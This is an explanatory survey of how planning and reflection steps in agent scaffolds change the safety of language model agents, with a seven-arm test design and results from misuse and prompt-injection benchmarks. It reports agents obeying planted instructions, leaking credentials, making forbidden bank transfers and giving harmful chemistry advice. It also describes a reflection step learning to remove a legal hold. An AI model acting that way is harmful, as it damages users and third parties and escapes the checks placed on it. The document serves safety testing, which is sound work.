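# How planning and reflection steps change the safety of language model agents, and how to test for it

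## What a scaffold adds to a language model, and what counts as a harmful action

A language model takes in text and produces text. A language model agent combines such a model with a program that lets it act, for example by searching a database, running code, sending an email or deleting a file. The prompts and program code around the model make up the scaffold, which some developers call a "harness". The scaffold determines when the program calls the model, what the model sees and which tools it may use. Many scaffolds also make the model write a plan before it acts, or review an action before the program runs it. Gringras (2026) points out in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that most safety benchmarks test a model without a scaffold, by giving it a prompt and evaluating its answer.

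Researchers disagree about whether planning and reflection steps make agents safer. Some argue that a model that has to write out its plan or reread its intended action gets more chances to recognise harm and stop, and that these safeguards are easy to add because they need no retraining. Others argue that the same steps make an agent better at finishing any task, including a harmful one, and that each added step is another place where a mistake or a planted instruction can enter and steer everything that follows.

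### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's programming agent, describes every agent as built around a single loop. The scaffold combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends the text to the model. The model returns either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies to the user or the scaffold reaches a step limit.

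A scaffold needs nothing more than this. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on 110 openly malicious tasks, used a "simple while loop" of this sort for its main tests. The loop has a scaffold depth of zero because there is no planning or review step between the request and the tool call.

The model only writes the database call, and the program decides whether to run it. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes the same division, in which the model proposes actions and the architecture around it validates, executes, limits and records them. A planning or reflection step can improve safety only by changing what the model proposes or by stopping a proposal before it reaches the tool.

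### Where the planning and reflection steps came from

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) adds written reasoning between an agent's actions. An agent ordinarily picks each action from a set A. *ReAct* enlarges this set to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, so the model can write a thought instead of acting. A thought has no effect outside the model and brings back no observation. The scaffold only appends the thought â(t) to the context, so that c(t+1) = (c(t), â(t)), and the thought can then influence what the model writes next.

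In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Google's PaLM-540B model completed 71% of tasks in its best ReAct trial, against 45% in the best trial without thoughts. The cause of such gains is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes them to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the test tasks, rather than to interleaved reasoning. Safety testers also have trouble isolating the effect of thoughts, because a scaffold that adds them usually adds examples and instructions too. Yao and colleagues also warned that an agent connected to the outside world might take harmful actions, and they limited their own agent to Wikipedia and a mock shop where it could not make real purchases.

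The prompt in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) begins with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", and then tells the model to carry out the plan step by step. The model used no tools and wrote the plan and solution as one piece of text, in answer to arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic puzzles. Across six arithmetic datasets, GPT-3 averaged 72.9% with this prompt, compared with 70.4% with the older instruction to think step by step. A longer prompt that included advice on calculation reached 76.7%.

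On 100 sampled problems, the longer prompt cut missing-step errors from 12 to 7, but misunderstandings of the problem stayed at 27. These numbers will not carry over to agents, because they come from school mathematics problems and an old model, but it is worth testing whether planning also helps agents avoid missing steps without helping them understand the task.

The best-known form of reflection happens after a failure. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and if the attempt fails, a Self-Reflection model writes down what went wrong and what to do differently. The scaffold keeps the last few of these notes, resets the environment and starts the Actor again. A ReAct agent using this method solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over repeated trials.

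Reflection's benefit depended heavily on whether the agent could reliably detect failure. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% unaided and 68% when it could write tests and reflect on the results. With reflection but no tests, it solved only 52%. Shinn and colleagues suggest that without tests the agent could not tell whether its program already worked, so it kept making damaging edits.

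An office cannot be reset after a mistake. A deleted record may be permanently lost, and a review after the deletion can only help prevent the next one. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) shortens the delay by scoring after each action, but by then the action has already happened. Irreversible actions therefore need a pre-execution check, which examines a proposed tool call before it runs. Shinn and colleagues suggested a similar safeguard, monitoring an agent's reflections for proper intent before it uses a tool. They also warned that their method increases the risks if someone misuses the agent.

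Since then much of the planning has moved into the model. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts older agents, in which outside code imposes the cycle of thought and action, with newer ones, in which the model has learned through reinforcement learning to plan and call tools by itself. It dates the change in planning from OpenAI's o1. A current model in a plain loop may therefore plan at length before its first tool call. Scaffold depth counts only the steps that the scaffold adds, so an agent with a depth of zero may still plan.

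### One task at four depths

In an invented example, an office manager asks an agent to clear out old customer records. The agent can search the customer database, read the company's shared documents and delete records. A search for customers with no activity in five years returns 1,200 records. The law requires the company to keep 90 of these, some for tax reasons and some because of a pending lawsuit. A retention policy in the shared documents explains which ones, but the manager has forgotten about it. A harmful action here is any deletion call that includes at least one of the 90 records.

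With a direct tool call, the model runs the search and passes all 1,200 record numbers to the delete tool. Nothing in the scaffold directs it to the retention policy, though it may check the policy anyway if its training has made it careful with deletions. It may also avoid the harm only because it gets the delete tool's syntax wrong, and a test that counts only harm will score that incompetence the same as care.

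Suppose the scaffold now asks for a plan before any action. If the plan begins with finding the retention rules, the 90 records are safe before the search runs. But the agent could instead plan to list the inactive customers, delete them in batches of 100, empty the recycle bin, and confirm that nothing remains. It would then do more damage than it would have done without a plan, because emptying the recycle bin destroys the copies someone could have used to restore the records. A plan can also make an agent more likely to ignore a warning. If the search results mark some records "legal hold", an agent that chooses each action as it goes might stop there, while an agent following a plan may continue to the next step.

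In acting with review, the model writes the deletion call, and before the call runs, the scaffold prompts a reviewer to check whether it is safe and fits the request. The reviewer might well object that the deletion is permanent and that nobody has looked up the retention rules, but this depends largely on what the scaffold shows it. If it sees only the request and the call, it will find that they match, because the manager wanted old records deleted and these are old records. A review after the action can make things worse. If the database blocks the deletion of records on legal hold, a Reflexion-style step will treat the block as a failure to learn from, and the lesson it writes may be to remove the hold first.

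Planning and review give the agent two chances to consider the retention policy. The plan also gives the reviewer a standard to check each call against, which helps if the plan is sound. If the plan omits the policy, every deletion agrees with the plan and the reviewer approves all twelve batches. A tester also can't assume that the two steps fail independently, especially when the same model performs both. If each step alone overlooks the policy in 30% of runs, both will overlook it in 9% of runs when the failures are independent, and in up to 30% when they coincide.

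### More text, more calls, more authority

"More scaffolding" can mean that the model writes more text before it acts, that the program calls the model more often, or that the agent gets more authority (more tools, wider permissions or fewer points where it has to ask first).

A scaffold can change the amount of text, the number of model calls and the agent's authority separately. A ReAct thought can add text without another call, because it can sit in the same output as the action that follows it. A pre-execution check usually does need another call, with its own prompt, its own selection of context and sometimes a different model. Authority can change without any planning or review. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gives an example from tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt never carried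 out the injected instruction in the reported trials, but in the logs it often put off financial actions whose details were unclear. The experimenters therefore changed what the agent would do without asking first by adding about a sentence to its prompt, which told it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification.

Nowaczyk treats the reasoning mode, the control structure and the range of permitted actions as separate design choices, and a tester should do the same. Comparing a chat model that cannot delete anything with a planning agent that can will mostly measure the effect of the delete tool. Even when agents have equal permissions, testers should be careful about what they identify as the cause of a difference in behavior. Gringras ran six models directly and through three scaffolds, and notes that each scaffold adds its own internal prompts, so the estimated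 effect is that of the whole scaffold as implemented.

### Three kinds of harm

The customer-records case is an example of unintended harm during a legitimate task. It would be misuse if the manager wanted the records gone before an audit, because the user would then be asking for the harm. It would be prompt injection if a customer had typed into a notes field an instruction to email the whole database to an outside address, and the agent obeyed it when it read the search results.

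Existing benchmarks divide along roughly these lines. *OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that operate a desktop computer, and covers deliberate misuse, prompt injection and "model misbehavior", a broader category than unintended harm. Other benchmarks cover one kind of harm each. *AgentHarm* tests requests from malicious users. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* has 300 tasks with wholly benign instructions, where the harm lies in the context or the outcome, and reports attack success rates above 90% even in safety-aligned models. Because the tasks were written to expose this problem, that figure is not an estimate of how often agents cause harm in ordinary office work.

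An added step may help with one kind of harm and not with another. A reviewer that compares each tool call with the user's request should catch the email to the outside address, because nobody asked for it. It will pass both the deletion before the audit and the innocent clear-out, because the user asked for each. If the reviewer also has the retention policy, it can flag both deletions. Similarly, a plan that the scaffold fixes before the agent reads any customer data leaves little room for an instruction hidden in that data, but its only protection against a harmful request is that it gives the model an early chance to refuse.

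### The basic measures

The refusal rate is the share of harmful tasks that the agent declines. It is easy to count but can mislead, because an agent that deletes 600 records and then refuses to continue has still done the harm. Andriushchenko and colleagues had their judge model check every message in a run, because an agent sometimes refuses after it has already run several tools.

They therefore relied mainly on a harm score, which measures how much of the harmful task the agent completed against a list of checks specific to that task. For a request to find a forger and order a fake passport, the checks test whether the agent called all the required tools, called them in the right order, wrote to the right address and actually requested the passport. Passing some checks earns partial credit. Refusal rate and harm score don't have to add up to 100%. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, refused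 22% of requests and had a harm score of 62.5%; the remainder presumably reflects tasks that it accepted but did not finish.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or injected instructions that produce the harmful result. For prompt injection, *AgentDojo* (2024) pairs each ordinary user task with an attacker's goal and counts the pairs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Some tests define success more strictly than others. *Render Before Reading* counts an attack as successful in its AgentDojo tests only if the agent completes the whole goal with the right arguments, but in a second set of tests the agent only has to call the attacker's chosen tool.

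The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) samples each single-turn request three times and counts the request as successful if any response is harmful. If the attempts are independent, a request that succeeds 20% of the time on one attempt succeeds 49% of the time by this measure. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a similar measure over N attempts alongside the plain success rate.

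Benign completion is the share of harmless tasks that the agent finishes correctly. *AgentHarm* pairs each malicious task with a harmless one, such as reporting a lost passport to the consulate instead of ordering a forged one. *AgentDojo* measures completion without an attack and "utility under attack", the share of cases in which the agent finishes the user's task with no side effects from the injection.

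To find what a scaffold changes, a tester subtracts. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* gives the formula:

ΔASR = ASR (with scaffold) − ASR (bare model)

If the harm rate rises from 20% to 26%, the difference is 6 percentage points, and a positive number means more harm. Gringras subtracts shares of safe answers instead, so a negative number means more harm there. When the harmful action is a tool call, the "bare" model still needs the plain loop and the same tools to act at all.

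A report of the difference in harm should also give the difference in how often the agents complete harmless tasks. Suppose that in the customer-records task the plain loop deletes protected records in 40 of 100 runs and a planning agent does so in 25, a fall of 15 points. If the planning agent also completes only 50 of 100 harmless deletion tasks, where the plain loop completed 90, it may be causing less harm only because it deletes fewer records of any kind.

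## Designing a comparison that isolates the planning or reflection step

The difference in harm rate between a planning agent and a plain loop measures the effect of planning only if the two agents are otherwise alike, and they rarely are. A scaffold that adds a review step also adds a prompt, at least one more model call and more text in the context. Any of these might change the harm rate even if the review itself does nothing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of an agent's memory if the comparison also changes the model, prompt, tasks, token budget, harness version or scoring procedure.

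### What else changes when a scaffold adds a step

Prompt wording alone can change the harm rate substantially. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same tools and requests, and changed only a few sentences at the end of the standing instructions. The share of runs without a forbidden tool call changed by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive. One ending was an instruction to verify, before calling any tool, that the action was authorized and appropriate for the model's role, which is very close to a reflection prompt but adds no step. To limit the effect of wording, a tester should use identical standing instructions in every arm (each version of the agent under test) and put new wording only in the prompt for the added step. The tester should also save the exact text the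 model receives at each call, because many scaffolds insert their own text.

Safety instructions inside a review prompt are a special case of this problem. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models in a minimal scaffold with no planning step. Among harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, it measured the share that led to an unsafe tool call once the model had tools. Safety reminders in the standing instructions cut that share from 37% to 11% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral 7B. If the same reminders had been in a review prompt, a tester might have credited the review for the drop. Testers can separate the two effects by comparing two versions of the review prompt, one that asks only whether the call is correct and complete and one that also asks whether it is safe.

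Prompts designed to increase reasoning often also specify what the model should consider. The high-effort prompt in *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) instructs the model to reason step by step and to evaluate potential pitfalls. An agent told to look for pitfalls before deleting customer records may well find one, even if it thinks only briefly.

Each call is another chance to refuse, so the control arm needs as many calls as the arm with the review. Suppose a model refuses a request on 10% of calls, whatever else the prompt contains. With three independent calls, it would refuse at least once in about 27% of runs, so adding two useless reviews to a single call would make the agent seem safer.

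Token budgets are harder to equalize. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) tests a reflection method that produced 1.7 times as many output tokens as the competing method. As a useful check afterward, the paper repeats the comparison on pairs of answers filtered by length, and the win rates stayed about the same. But removing a planning step can also make an agent use more computation. *AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on biology software. Merging its separate planner and executor reduced task success from 88.9% to 65.4% and raised API costs by 55%, which the paper attributes to repeated trial and error. If planning makes runs shorter, forcing the totals to match would remove part of its effect. It is better to give every arm the same token cap per call, report how many tokens each arm used, and test the effect of extra text with a separate control.

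A planning step can also give the agent information. In *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026), a study of programming agents, the planning phase could run for up to 500 turns, during which the agent explored the code but did not change it. In the customer-records task, an agent with that much time to explore would probably come across the retention policy, and the tester couldn't tell whether writing the plan or reading the documents had saved the 90 records. The tester can either take tools away during planning or let the control arm explore in the same way without asking it for a plan.

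The comparison also depends on what stays in the model's context later in the run. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) distinguishes agents that keep all their earlier reasoning in context, those that do all their reasoning before the first action, and those whose scaffold removes earlier reasoning at each turn. An agent of the first kind and one of the third could write the same warning about legal holds at step two, but only the first would still have it in context at step nine.

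Differences in tools or step limits between arms can make a planning or reflection step look safer or more harmful than it is. An extra tool gives an agent another way to cause harm, while counting planning turns towards the step limit leaves fewer steps for harmful actions. For example, if the limit is 15 steps and planning takes five, the agent can't finish twelve batches of deletions, so it will look more careful than it is. Giving every arm the same tools and the same number of tool actions, and counting planning and review turns separately, avoids both problems.

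Testers will notice some differences only if they check the settings. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) compares models with thinking switched off and on under an identical system prompt, but each mode has its own sampling settings, so randomness changes along with thinking. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, may send some subtasks to a smaller model. When Thangarajah and colleagues forced it to use Claude Opus 4.5 for every call in the planning role, the agent's score fell from 56.0% to 54.2%. They also found that one model solved 44.2% of issues under Claude Code but 8.4% under OpenCode, another scaffold, because OpenCode could not parse most of its tool calls. The same parsing failures would have made the agent look almost harmless in a safety test.

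### The arms, in order

Every arm of the comparison runs the same model version on the same set of tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends matching the task order and sources of randomness as far as the system allows, and analyzing the results as pairs. Pairing removes differences in task difficulty from the comparison. The worked evaluation later on covers how many tasks are needed.

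The baseline is the model in a simple loop with the full set of tools but without the planning or reflection step. A chat model without tools is a poor substitute. Gupta and colleagues found that 10% to 52% of the harmful requests a model refused in chat led to unsafe calls when it had tools, though they also reworded the requests to mention the tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes models that make the tool call and then decline the request in text, so the tester has to check the calls in every arm.

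A model may plan even without an added planning step, since a reasoning model writes intermediate text before each tool call (*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*, 2026). The comparison then measures what the added step contributes beyond the model's own reasoning. The tester should keep the reasoning setting the same in all arms and report it, and if the model allows it, repeat the core comparison with reasoning turned down.

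The remaining conditions are planning alone, reflection alone and both together. Adding or removing one component at a time takes fewer runs but can miss how components interact. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes two components that help only when both are present, which neither single change would reveal. Its researchers tested four components and ran eight of the 16 possible combinations, chosen so that they could estimate each component's effect separately from the interactions between pairs. Planning and reflection make only four combinations, including the one with neither, so there is little reason to skip any.

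Removing reflection from a complete agent estimates only what reflection adds when every other component is already present. The effect of adding reflection to a plain loop could be quite different. In *YouRA* (2026), developers removed reflection from their research agent, and its overall quality score fell by 0.87 over 30 matched pairs of model and task. The sample was too small to rank reflection against the other components they removed.

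Testers most often leave out the arm with an equal amount of neutral text. In this arm, the model gets an extra call and writes about as much as it would in a plan or a review, but on something that shouldn't affect its decision, such as a summary of how the tools format dates. *The Little Scientist* (2026) includes a similar control, in which an agent without the scaffold's reasoning steps still files records of its work. The paper also uses a "floor prompt", which contains only the problem, the evaluation interface, a baseline and the last attempt.

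Filler can itself change how a model performs. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* replaced the thoughts in the prompt's worked examples with a stock phrase that had no information about the task. Success in the household game ALFWorld rose from 27.6% to 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 23.3% to 36.6% for GPT-4, but fell from 56.6% to 30% for Claude 3 Opus. Each model therefore needs its own filler arm. Asking the model to restate the user's request would be a bad filler in a misuse test, because restating a harmful request may itself prompt a refusal.

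The last two arms add the same safety sentence, one to the review prompt and the other to the instructions of the plain loop, which has no review step.

| Arm | Added step | Safety wording | Compare with | What the difference estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | No | – | Baseline |
| B | Neutral text of equal length | No | A | Extra calls and text |
| C | Planning | No | B | The plan itself |
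| D | Review | No | B | The review itself |
| E | Planning and review | No | C and D | What each step adds to the other |
| F | Review | Yes | D | Safety wording in the review |
| G | None | Yes | A | Safety wording without a review |

Arm E has two added steps, so a strict test would also give it a filler arm of double length.

Suppose that in the customer-records task, arm A deletes protected records in 40 of 100 runs and arm F in 22. A tester who ran only these two arms would report that reflection cuts harm by 18 percentage points. If arm D deletes them in 37 runs and arm G in 25, one sentence in the instructions can achieve most of that reduction without a review step.

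### Two designs to borrow from

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, varied whether the model had tools and kept the prompts and policies identical. They simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B each received every request three times: without tools, with a transfer tool that recorded violations but let them through, and with a transfer tool that blocked them. There were 50 requests of each of five kinds, none of them attacks, for a total of 1,500 runs.

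The table gives the share of runs with tools in which the model attempted or completed a forbidden transfer.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous ("an internal adjustment") | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the policy, but Mistral did in 18% of the arithmetic and emergency requests and 2% of the authority requests. The abstract's claim that both models complied perfectly is therefore true only of Llama.

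Part of this contrast comes from the study's setup. A model without tools cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the study compares what a model writes in one condition with what it does in the other. A test of planning avoids this problem because the agent can act with or without the planning step, so the tester can count the same event in both conditions.

Yu and colleagues also count attempted violations separately from completed ones, which is worth copying, although their figures are hard to interpret. For Llama's arithmetic requests, they report attempts in 82% of cases and completed violations in 41%, and conclude that enforcement stopped the rest. But the 41% comes from the condition that let violations through. It is also exactly half of 82%, which is what would result if 41 of 50 runs broke the rule in each condition and the calculation divided the completed violations by all 100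 runs.

In one example, an agent asked to send $2,000 began with a $1,000 transfer in one condition and the full $2,000 in the other, before the bank had returned anything in either. This happened even though the models ran at temperature 0, which is meant to remove random variation, so testers should repeat runs at that setting too.

The study covers one task in one simulated bank, with two older open models and requests that the researchers chose to strain the policy. Its percentages don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary work. Yu and colleagues say that other domains, such as healthcare and cybersecurity, still need testing.

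*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a better model for varying the planning step itself. It compares four agents on whether their tool calls would run without errors, so its results concern capability, but the design would suit a safety test. The first is a ReAct agent. The second also writes a plan but is free to ignore it. In the third, the scaffold gives the agent its plan as an explicit guide during execution. The fourth adds a verifier that checks the plan before execution for missing tools, wrong arguments and unmet preconditions, and the planner can revise it, up to a limit of five candidate plans.

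Rezaeian and colleagues give all four agents the same tasks, tool descriptions and decoding rule. In two of the three benchmarks, they also limit each model call to 4,000 tokens and each agent to ten rounds of action. They count planning and verification as overhead of the method, not as part of the ten rounds.

Comparing the second and third rungs would be especially useful in a safety test. If harm rises only on the third rung, the likely cause is sticking to the plan rather than writing it.

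The top rung adds verification, revision and extra computation all at once, a weakness that Rezaeian and colleagues acknowledge. In a follow-up, they tried a sham verifier that accepted every plan without looking at it. The sham also told the executor that its plan had been accepted, and task success fell 7.3 points below that of a matched agent that got no such message (95% interval: 1.2 to 14.0 points). In a safety test, a false approval could well make an agent take more risks, so a sham reviewer should send the agent no message. The ladder also lacks an agent with verification but no plan, so arm D in the table of arms above adds one.

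### A planning step is not a fixed dose

Even a well-controlled comparison measures one kind of planning in one scaffold. Thangarajah and colleagues tested Qwen3-Coder-30B under three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Under each scaffold, they gave the model the same instruction to write a repair plan of at most eight steps without changing any code, and then follow it.

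| Scaffold | No plan | Self-written plan | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.8% | 48.2% | 5.4 |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.4% | 1.4 |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4% | 37.2% | 1.8 |

These gains are 27, 7 and 9 issues, with one attempt at each, so the difference between the two smaller gains is not meaningful. The larger gain under Claude Code is harder to attribute to chance. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from writing a plan only if it already knows the scaffold's way of working, but they note that the scaffolds also differ in tool formats, turn management and context handling.

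The effect of a plan also depends on the model and the planner. A version of the model fine-tuned only on planning turns solved 53.8% of issues without a plan and 53.2% with one. The original model, working from a plan by Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 57.8%, 15 points more than it did with no plan. These scores all measure software fixing, so effects on safety may not vary in the same way. But a safety result for "planning" is hard to interpret without knowing the scaffold, the model that wrote the plan, the tools that model had while writing it, and how strictly the scaffold made the agent follow it. Running the core comparison under a second scaffold would show whether the result depends on the first.

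The planner result is also relevant to the dispute over why ReAct improves performance. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the gains to the worked examples in the prompt rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. Moving all the thoughts in those examples to the front raised GPT-4's success rate from 23.3% to 43.3% and lowered Claude 3 Opus's from 56.6% to 50%. When both examples came from a different household task than the one being tested, no model succeeded more than 6.6% of the time, and GPT-4 never succeeded.

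That critique tested models from 2024 or earlier on one text game, with only 60 tasks each for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Developers have since begun training models to alternate reasoning with tool calls. MiniMax-M2, for example, was trained to do this and to carry its reasoning forward, so it doesn't need examples in the prompt. The critique's results don't settle whether this trained reasoning helps.

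Newer evidence also suggests that the content of a plan matters. In the DCAS experiments under Claude Code, the executor and the two-turn procedure stayed the same while the planner changed, and success rose from 48.2% with the model's own plan to 57.8% with Sonnet's. That difference would be unlikely if any text in the plan's place helped equally. It doesn't prove that Sonnet was better at planning, because a stronger planner may also learn more while exploring the code and pass that information on in its plan. The experiment also had no filler arm, so the 5.4-point gain from the model's own plan could come partly from extra exploration and extra text.

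## Comparing the bare model with the complete agent

Many experiments on scaffolds and safety are coarser than the seven-arm design. They keep the model fixed, add a complete scaffold and measure how the harm rate changes, as Gringras did with six models. Developers need this comparison to decide whether to release a particular agent, but it shows much less about planning or reflection, because those steps are only part of what changes.

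### Five chemistry scaffolds and four GPT models

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (October 2026) tested five existing scaffolds for scientific research agents, each with four OpenAI models. Every combination, and each model on its own, received the same 50 requests for help in making a chemical compound more dangerous. The study sent the requests as written, in two fixed rewordings, and through an adaptive attack, which revises a request based on the answers it gets.

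A direct request or fixed rewording counted as a success if at least one of three sampled answers was harmful. Three judges, all running on GPT-5.5, decided which answers were harmful. They scored the text of the answers, so the results concern harmful advice rather than harmful tool calls.

The table gives the attack success rate for direct requests.

| System | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
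|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

With GPT-5.2, three scaffolds raised the rate of harmful answers by 18, 22 and 70 percentage points. STELLA stayed at the baseline or 2 points below it with every model, and GPT-6-Luna's rate barely changed under any scaffold. Across the 20 combinations of model and scaffold, the rate rose in ten, stayed the same in six and fell in four. Each request accounts for 2 points, so many of the small differences reflect only one or two requests. DrugAgent's effect on GPT-5.2 was much larger, raising the number of harmful answers from one to 36.

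The study's capability test doesn't support the idea that scaffolds raise the harm rate by making the model better at chemistry. On 50 graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 62% to 76% under STELLA, which left the harm rate unchanged. Accuracy fell to 28% under DrugAgent, which raised the harm rate most. These questions don't measure whether the harmful answers would work, and the researchers leave expert assessment of that to future studies.

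When asked directly, GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46% of requests, compared with only 8.7% inside DrugAgent, yet its average harm rate was under 3% in both cases. A tester who counted only refusals would therefore report a large loss of safety that the harm rates don't show. Some of the answers that were neither refusals nor harmful may be harmless only because they are incomplete or wrong, and the researchers warn that technical errors are unlikely to prevent harm for long as models improve.

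Combining the three samples differently can also reverse a result. With one of the rewordings, STELLA lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's average rate from 26.7% to 22.7% but raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer from 36% to 40%.

The adaptive attack produced much larger increases for the three newer models.

| System | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
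| Model alone | 56% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| CACTUS | 36% | 60% | 66% | 24% |
| ChemToolAgent | 76% | 60% | 42% | 26% |
| Biomni | 76% | 56% | 50% | 28% |
| STELLA | 62% | 54% | 50% | 30% |
| DrugAgent | 58% | 38% | 28% | 8% |

GPT-6-Luna, which had looked stable on direct requests, rose by 6 to 28 points. The largest increase came with STELLA, the scaffold with the best record on direct requests. Testing only direct requests would have missed both results.

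The size of these increases is less certain than their direction. The researchers ran the adaptive search only once for each system because of its cost. The search also bases each new attempt on the target's last answer, so the bare model and the agent did not receive the same text. It did surprisingly badly against the newer bare models. With GPT-5.5, it succeeded on 2% of requests, while one of the fixed rewordings succeeded on 26%. Part of the increase from bare model to agent may therefore come from the search's poor performance against the bare model.

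A stricter comparison uses each system's highest rate across the four conditions. By that measure, the scaffolds raise GPT-5.5's rate by 26 to 34 points instead of 36 to 58, and GPT-6-Luna's by 2 to 14 points instead of 6 to 28. The increase remains large for GPT-5.5 but becomes modest for GPT-6-Luna, where DrugAgent's increase amounts to a single request.

The researchers say they do not yet know which parts of the scaffolds are responsible. They list the instructions, added context, repeated model calls, tools and the program's control of the sequence as possible causes. In an exploratory test, they disabled some components of STELLA and Biomni and repeated the adaptive attack:

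| Configuration | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 2% |
| STELLA, complete | 54% | 30% |
| STELLA without external tools | 52% | 28% |
| STELLA without memory | 56% | 34% |
| Biomni, complete | 56% | 28% |
| Biomni without tools | 60% | 22% |

Each removal changed the result by at most three requests out of 50, so most of the increase remained without the external tools or the memory. However, the removals were incomplete, because STELLA kept its code interpreter, which it needs to produce its final answer. None of these configurations removed a planning or review step on its own, so the effect of those steps is unknown.

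### Changing one scaffold for another

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) compared complete agents with one another in *HarnessRisk*, with no bare-model baseline. Their benchmark tests prompt injection rather than misuse. In each of 128 simulated cases, the user gives the agent a harmless task over three messages, and an item the agent handles along the way, such as a web page or an extension, contains an attacker's instruction. They tested 14 pairs of model and scaffold (four models under three scaffolds each, and two more models under OpenClaw only) and repeated every case three times.

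Across all 14 pairs, attack success ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%. The table gives the rates for the four models that ran under all three scaffolds.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 carried out the attacker's goal more than four times as often under OpenClaw as under Nanobot. It completed the user's task about equally often, in 95.3% of runs under OpenClaw and 92.9% under Nanobot, so Nanobot did not make it safer simply by making it do less. DeepSeek's improvement under Nanobot is harder to interpret because its task completion fell from 94.5% to 80%.

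The ranking of the models also depends on the scaffold. GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four under Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 was the safest under the other two. The ranking of the scaffolds varies by model too. Hermes was the least safe of the three for DeepSeek and the safest for MiniMax, so scaffold depth alone does not determine safety.

Bai and colleagues suggest that the scaffolds differ in how they show the model where text came from and who authorized it. In the logs, GLM-5.2 gave away newly changed credentials under OpenClaw but refused the corresponding request under Nanobot. Bai and colleagues caution that individual runs like these don't establish the cause. Scoring errors are unlikely to explain a 42-point gap, since the GPT-5.4 evaluator agreed with fixed rules on attack success in 89.7% of 360 sampled runs.

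They did not test a reflection step, but they did record how often an agent explicitly identified a concrete security risk during a run, which bears on reflection. Across models and scaffolds, attacks tended to succeed less often against agents that identified risks more often. But GLM-5.2 identified a risk in 92.2% of its OpenClaw runs and still carried out the attacker's goal in 54.7%. Under Hermes it identified a risk in only 61.9% of runs, and the attacks succeeded less than half as often. Kimi and MiniMax also identified risks less often under Hermes than under OpenClaw, and attacks on them succeeded less often too. A review step that gets the agent to write a warning may therefore do little unless the scaffold also stops the action.

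The press has reported a more dramatic difference in a second comparison of scaffolds. Underhill (2026), in *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results*, reports that Kimi K2.6's attack success rate was about 1% under one scaffold and 24% under another. The figures come from the cybersecurity company Lasso Security. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security* (2026) describes the experiment in more detail and includes explanations from Lasso engineer Michael Sromin.

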